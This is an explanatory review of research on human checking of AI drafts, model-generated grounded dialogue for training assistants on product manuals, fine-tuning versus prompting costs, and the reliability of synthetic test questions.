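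The sample was small, and the detailed findings about false suggestions depend on only about 18 replies. Four of the researchers divided the scoring, and a fifth checked it for consistency. They did not know which intervention each person had received, but they could see the suggestion, so they could often have told whether it was false. The paper gives no measure of agreement between independent raters.

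Ashktorab and colleagues also state that the interventions improved quality overall, but the p-value for that effect was 0.079. If the interventions had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. With 34 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, so the result doesn't show that the interventions are useless.

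The suggestions came from Flan-T5-XXL and a fine-tuned version of it. Half of the suggestions in the experiment were false, which gave people good reason to stay alert. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but each one could be harder to catch, because an annotator who has just approved fifty sound drafts has much less reason to stay alert.

### Reviewing AI suggestions in medicine

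In *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists were much more easily misled. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

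Mammograms are hard to interpret, whereas the HR employees could check a suggestion against a page of text, which probably explains much of the difference. This suggests that annotators should have the exact passage beside each draft, and that a company shouldn't rely on expertise alone to keep false drafts out of its examples.

Human review can remove most errors when reviewers know what to look for. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Before reading the draft, an annotator could guard against this by listing the facts that a complete reply needs.

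Drafts don't always save time either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did almost always had to edit them. Many felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

A company can measure how well its annotators check drafts by occasionally planting errors in some of them. If it changes a dehumidifier's cleaning interval from two weeks to five in 40 drafts and annotators correct 34, they have missed 15% of the errors. The company should remove the planted errors before training, and can use that rate to decide how many of the other conversations need a second reviewer.

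## Can a model write the example conversations from the documents?

A company can have a model write thousands of example conversations, called synthetic dialogue, from a product manual for much less than annotators would charge. These conversations are supposed to teach an assistant not to invent rules, but the model that writes them also invents rules, so an assistant trained on them may learn to do the same.

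Annotators also make mistakes, but different people make different ones. One model may make the same mistake every time it writes about a page, and a second copy of that model will probably approve it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by dividing the writing into small steps, having a different model check the result, and deciding on the answers before the model writes any conversation.

### Writing in small steps

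*Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Few-Shot Generation of Content-Grounded QA Conversations* (Sultan, Ganhotra and Fernandez Astudillo, 2024) divides each exchange into four steps, called states. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This IBM method uses a separate prompt for each piece of reasoning, and can also use a different model for each. In the table, d is the document and c is the conversation so far.

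| State | Output | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Write the user's question | q | d, c |
| Decide whether the document answers it | Yes or no | q, d, c |
| Locate the supporting sentences | s | q, d, c |
| Write the reply | r | q, s, c |

If the second state returns "no", the program inserts a fixed reply saying that the document has no answer, so the model cannot invent one. The program then adds q and r to the conversation and starts again.

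Suppose the product page for the dehumidifier has four sentences:

1. Rinse the filter every two weeks.
2. Let the filter dry before you put it back.
3. A red light means the tank is full.
4. The tank holds three litres.

The four states might produce this draft.

| Customer's question | Answer on the page? | Sentence | Draft reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often should I rinse the filter? | Yes | 1 | Every two weeks. |
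| Can it go in the dishwasher? | No | None | Sorry, the page doesn't answer that. |
| Why is there a red light? | Yes | 3 | The tank is full. The light goes out a minute after you empty it. |
| It's been two minutes. Is it broken? | No | None | Sorry, the page doesn't answer that. |

The model found the right sentence for the red light but still made up the minute. A filter that compares each claim with the page should catch this and cut the second sentence of the reply. It should also cut the last question, which the customer asks only because of the invented minute. Three sound examples remain, including the unanswerable one about the dishwasher.

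Sultan and colleagues wrote six short conversations by hand as examples for the prompts. Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023, then wrote conversations about 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In some versions a second model, Flan-UL2-20B, handled the two middle states.

| Steps added between question and reply | Model for those steps | Faithfulness score | Answerable questions recognised | Unanswerable questions recognised |
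|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.8 | 87.8% | 44.0% |
| Answerability | Falcon | 72.8 | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Answerability | Flan | 86.5 | 68.7% | 85.9% |
| Answerability and sentences | Falcon | 80.6 | 67.1% | 55.5% |
| Answerability and sentences | Flan | 88.6 | 74.2% | 85.6% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 16.8%" is the difference, in points, between the first and last rows. Faithfulness rose by nearly 15 points when a second model, Flan, checked answerability, but by only one point when Falcon did the check itself. The tradeoff was that the best version declined about a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

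Sultan and colleagues used models instead of people to check the conversations, because long conversations are expensive to annotate in large numbers. One model scored faithfulness, and another, Mixtral-8x7B, supplied the reference answers.

#### Training on the output

They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Falcon-7B, and tested it on two public collections of human conversations: DoQA, about cooking, films and travel, and QuAC, about Wikipedia articles. The score combines A, the overlap in words with the reference answers to answerable questions, and U, the percentage of unanswerable questions that the model declined:

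score = 2AU / (A + U)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low, so a model can't score well by declining everything.

| Training conversations | Cooking | Films | Travel | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from the same collection | 36.6 | 32.2 | 35.9 | 49.7 |
| Synthetic | 34.3 | 29.7 | 30.5 | 42.4 |
| Synthetic, then human | 50.4 | 45.1 | 49.8 | 59.8 |

Models trained only on synthetic conversations did slightly worse on DoQA, and clearly worse on QuAC, than models trained on human ones. Adding synthetic conversations to the human data raised the score by 10.1 to 13.9 points. Some of that gain may come from quantity, because the researchers added 10,000 synthetic conversations to DoQA's roughly 1,000 human training conversations. They didn't test adding 10,000 human conversations instead.

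The experiment also shows errors passing from the synthetic data to the trained model. Falcon-7B declined 43% of QuAC's unanswerable questions after training on conversations from the simplest method, which has no middle steps, and 83% after training on conversations from the full method. The combined scores were nearly the same (40.7 and 42.3) because the first model did better on answerable questions. A company that looked only at the combined score could therefore choose the model that makes up more answers.

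All these models are obsolete, but newer work supports writing conversations in steps. *ToolWeave* (2026), also from IBM, covers conversations in which an assistant operates other software. When a model writes a whole conversation at once, it often makes up details, such as an account number, that neither the user nor the software has supplied. *ToolWeave*'s structured method reduced these invented details. Llama-3.1-70B scored 39.8% on a standard test after training on *ToolWeave*'s conversations, and 23.5% after training on an earlier synthetic set.

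### Several documents and a model judge

A deployed assistant usually has to search, and the passages it receives change during the conversation. *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation* (Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues, 2024) simulates these searches when generating conversations. A model writes the opening question from one document, a search engine retrieves passages for it, and the model answers from those passages. At each later turn, the model writes a question based on the conversation and the passages so far, and the program searches again and adds any new passages to the set. The model therefore has to write answers even when the passages include the irrelevant text that real searches return.

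The researchers use a taxonomy of question types to vary the questions. An opening question may ask for a fact, a comparison, a combination of information from several passages, or something the documents don't contain. Later questions follow up, ask for clarification or correct a misunderstanding. The model produced the intended type only 5% of the time when shown three examples of it, but more than 90% of the time when instructed to reason step by step towards it.

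Finally, a model judge labels each answer correct or incorrect, and the program discards the incorrect ones. The judge is Mixtral-8x7B, the same model that wrote the conversations, so it may approve its own mistakes.

In a sample of 712 exchanges, annotators rated 73.1% of all answers correct, and 83.6% of answers to answerable questions. These figures imply that they rated only about one in eight replies to unanswerable questions correct, though an assistant most needs good examples for such questions. The researchers left unanswerable questions out of the filtered training data.

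How much a filter helps depends on how many of the errors it catches. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 73 right and 27 wrong, and the judge that filters them rejects a tenth of the right ones. If the judge catches two thirds of the wrong answers, about 66 right and 9 wrong remain, so 12% of the training data is wrong. If it catches only a third, because it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, 21% is wrong.

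Lee and colleagues trained two models on human conversations and on synthetic ones about the same kinds of document. The table shows the word overlap, from 0 to 1, between Llama-2-13B's answers to answerable questions and the reference answers.

| Test collection | Human training data | Synthetic | Synthetic, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| QuAC | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
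| OR-QuAC, which requires search | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| CoQA, with very short reference answers | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model with synthetic training did at least as well on the first three. CoQA's reference answers average 2.5 tokens, so scoring against them penalises a model that replies in sentences. Annotators who compared the replies directly preferred the model with synthetic training in 66% of cases and the other model in 7%.

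The large gain from filtering on OR-QuAC is harder to interpret because the filtered data also left out all unanswerable questions. A model trained without them will decline to answer less often, which helps on a test where every question has an answer but could do harm in an HR assistant. Lee and colleagues left unanswerable questions in multi-document conversations to future work, because a question can't be identified as unanswerable until the search has run. A company could check after the search and keep the questions that the retrieved passages don't answer.

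*VAKRA* (2026) uses similar turn-by-turn retrieval to create test conversations. Its model writes three candidate questions at each turn, and the program selects one. Sometimes it then merges two successive questions and leaves out the first answer, so the assistant has to work out that answer itself.

### Settling the answers first

*Bottom-Up Synthesis of Knowledge-Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogues with Iteratively Self-Refined Prompts* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first produces separate question-answer pairs and then joins several of them into a conversation. Top-down methods instead ask a model to write a whole conversation from an outline.

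Researchers at Columbia University and Walmart started with 20 human-written questions for each of six product types. A model compared its own questions with the human ones and revised its instructions until they stopped changing, after about six rounds. For each question, the program then looked up the relevant product attribute, such as weight, and a model wrote an answer from that value. If the database had no value, the program used a template apology instead. A model was then given another prompt to add greetings and links between the question-answer pairs.

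This method produced 6,000 shopping conversations. Each had about eight turns, and the assistant didn't have the information in an average of 1.3 of them. People rated samples from 1 to 5 against conversations from PLACES, a top-down method that also had the product data in its prompt.

| Quality | Top-down, rated by people | Bottom-up, rated by people | Top-down, rated by GPT-4o | Bottom-up, rated by GPT-4o |
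|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.55 | 4.70 |
| Informative | 4.25 | 3.78 | 3.55 | 3.95 |
| Overall | 3.59 | 3.63 | 3.90 | 4.25 |

People rated the bottom-up conversations more truthful but less informative, probably because of the apologies. GPT-4o rated them more informative, so a company that used only a model judge would have missed the drawback. Qian and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the conversations, so it isn't clear whether an assistant trained on them would also be more truthful.

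They also present the method as a way to protect confidential product data, since only a model on the company's own computers uses the database. An outside model can safely write the questions, but if it also joins the pairs, it receives the finished answers, which contain the data. The company would need to keep that step in-house too, and check that joining the pairs hadn't changed any answer.

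*CMT-RAG* (2026) goes further by rearranging questions from an existing collection into conversations and keeping their answers, so the model only writes the wording of some questions. This largely removes the circular risk for answers, but the method needs reliable answers to start with. A company has these for facts in a product database, such as weights and prices, but somebody still has to produce them for a new manual in ordinary prose.

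### An experiment with a television manual

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) come closest to the case of a company with one manual and no transcripts. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to answer single questions about a Samsung television from passages of its manual, but not to hold conversations.

One training set used 534 questions from annotators. In the others, a model wrote 416 questions and answers from the same sections of the manual. The researchers compared self-training, in which Llama learns from examples it wrote, with distillation, in which it learns from examples written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Three people judged each model's answers to 100 questions. Half of these questions came from online forums, and those were often impossible to answer from the manual.

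| Model | Hallucinated answers | Good answers, including correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 13 | 75 |
| Llama, annotators' questions | 14 | 69 |
| Llama, examples by GPT-4o | 9 | 78 |
| Llama, its own examples | 7 | 82 |
| Llama, its own examples plus 100 refusals | 6 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 9 | 88 |

Annotators wrote only the questions in the human data. Llama also wrote the answers in that set, and one of the researchers corrected them by hand, so comparing it with the synthetic data does not fully compare human writing with a model's. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the annotators' questions were harder to learn from because they were more varied and less like the text Llama had been trained on. In a further test, training on the examples that were least predictable to Llama led to more unsupported claims than training on the most predictable ones.

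Llama hallucinated less after training on synthetic examples that it had written and GPT-4o had corrected. Because a stronger model edited all the examples, this result does not settle the worry about circularity. When the researchers had a larger Llama model correct the answers to the annotators' questions, the model became less accurate after training.

To create the refusals, the researchers paired a question with a random passage and had Llama explain that the passage didn't contain the answer. This took little effort and seems to have helped, although random passages are easy to reject, like the unrelated questions in Doc2Dial. The rise from 75 to 91 good answers is statistically significant, but the fall from 13 to 6 hallucinations could be due to chance.

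### Fine-tune a small model or prompt a large one?

In 2024, a company might have needed such training just to keep an assistant close to the company's documents. Strong models now do this much better from instructions alone, so the company has to ask what fine-tuning would add.

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, a report from the competition based on IBM's MTRAG conversations, gives the score of each of the team's models working alone with the right passages. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three large open models, all without special training, scored between 0.71 and 0.75. Meno-Lite, a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained partly for grounded answers, scored 0.59, close to the 0.61 of an ordinary model more than four times its size. Meno-Lite also answered almost half of the unanswerable questions, even though those came with no passages.

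The team found that examples can help without any training. GLM-4.6 scored 0.38 on underspecified questions with four example conversations in the prompt, compared with 0.34 with carefully revised instructions. A product expert can write and check four conversations in an afternoon, so a company that uses this method can avoid the circular risk.

Fine-tuning helps small models more than large ones. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) reports that training brought a model with 7 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4o on questions about long documents, with much less computing. *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a small model to turn questions into database queries raised it from 36% correct to about 55%, while training was largely unnecessary for Gemini 2.5. Explaining a policy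 is a different task, but the same pattern is plausible there because a large model has less left to learn from a few thousand examples.

#### Cost

A cheaper model can cost more if people have to correct it. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, calculate the expected cost of a correct answer at BMW as:

cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

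G is the cost of generating an answer, V is the cost of having a person check it, and H is the cost of having a person find the answer without the model. S is the chance that the model is right, and R is the chance that the user tries again after a wrong answer. The researchers set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

Suppose users never try again, so R is 0. A model priced at 1 cent that is right 90% of the time costs $0.21 per correct answer. One priced at a tenth of a cent that is right 70% of the time costs about $0.40. The formula assumes that users notice every wrong answer. It therefore leaves out the harm from wrong answers that users believe, which makes the less accurate model look better than it is.

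Sturm and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning on questions about car manuals and quality reports. Retrieval gave the lowest cost per correct answer, and open models using it matched GPT-4o on the manuals. Fine-tuning did worse than retrieval, and adding it to retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either Llama model's accuracy on the manuals. However, they trained the models to remember facts, not to answer from a document as in the IBM work, so this isn't a test of grounded dialogue training.

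Their 2025 prices show that a small model saves money when few people use it at once. On rented hardware running at full capacity, Llama-3.3-70B cost $0.38 per million input tokens, against $2.75 for GPT-4o. With only six simultaneous users, Llama's cost rose to $6.45 per million, while a model with 3 billion parameters cost $0.52. An HR assistant may have few users at any moment, so a company that wants to run its own model has a reason to choose a small one, which may make training worthwhile.

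#### Privacy

Companies usually run a model in-house to keep documents away from an outside supplier, which matters for severance terms or the manual of an unannounced product. They can do this without fine-tuning by prompting a large open model. Fine-tuning alone also doesn't guarantee that the documents stay in-house. In the television experiment, the finished assistant could run privately, but GPT-4o had processed the training examples. With a confidential manual, the company would need its own model that was good enough to correct the examples, and it could then consider using that model as the assistant.

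It makes sense for most companies to prompt a strong model first, measure its errors, and fine-tune only if they need a small model for cost or privacy reasons.

### Testing an assistant before launch

Synthetic dialogue may now be more useful for testing than for training, since a model can write hundreds of test questions from a new manual overnight.

In *RAG-DIVE* (2026), a model plays a user with a set role and adapts each question to the assistant's last reply, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. The model also writes the correct answer from the document, so another model can grade the reply. But every question has to be answerable, so the method doesn't test whether the assistant abstains.

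Synthetic tests seem to be better at comparing some choices than others. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, ranked several versions of an assistant with synthetic questions and again with human ones. Two of their four collections came from staff questions at the software company Pega. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau:

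τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

When they varied how many passages the search supplied, average agreement was between 0.67 and 0.84 on the measures that compared answers with a reference. Four versions make six pairs, so one reversed pair gives 0.67. When they varied the model that wrote the answers, agreement was often low and sometimes negative. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and answers and was also one of the models tested, which may have favoured answers in its style. The human benchmark wasn't neutral either, because experts made Pega's reference answers by editing those of an existing assistant.

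Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found that synthetic questions can mislead about search as well. While building an assistant for a Warsaw university faculty, they asked students what they had recently needed to know.

| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions without a matching page | 0% | 49% |
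| Right page in top five, embedding search | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Right page in top five, embedding and keyword search | 89.6% | 52.7% |

A synthetic question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students typed things like "Timetable?" The combined search did better on the synthetic questions but not on the students' questions, and it took 2.7 seconds instead of 1.6. Both searches scored 54.5% on the students' questions, which a program could have matched by ignoring the question and always returning the five most requested pages.

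The two studies are compatible. Supplying more passages tends to help with any kind of question, so the benefit appears in both kinds of test. Keyword search helps mainly with long questions full of specific terms, which models write and students don't. Generating more synthetic questions of the same kind wouldn't have solved this, since random samples of 165 gave nearly the same score as all 1,851.

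Kucia and Gawlik recommend using both synthetic and real questions. Synthetic questions can check that the search finds every page, including pages people rarely need. The real questions came from only 89 students, and many companies could describe a new product to that many staff who haven't worked on it and ask what they would want to know.

The circular risk returns when a model also writes the expected answers. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had model judges examine 975 synthetic test tasks for airline and retail assistants. In the low-scoring airline tasks, they found expected answers that included invented steps, left out required ones, or called for actions the policy forbids. In one task, the customer only wants to cancel a flight, but the expected answer begins by helping to change the booking and asking for a payment method, so an assistant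 that followed the airline's policy would fail the test.

Stronger models wrote better tests, and the judges' scores for 50 tasks agreed moderately to strongly with those of one human annotator. A company can reduce the risk further by deriving expected answers from structured data, as Sierra did when it generated its fictional bank's documents from a single database. For other answers, a person should read the policy whenever the assistant and the expected answer disagree. This check will miss cases where both make the same mistake, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the tests the assistant passes.
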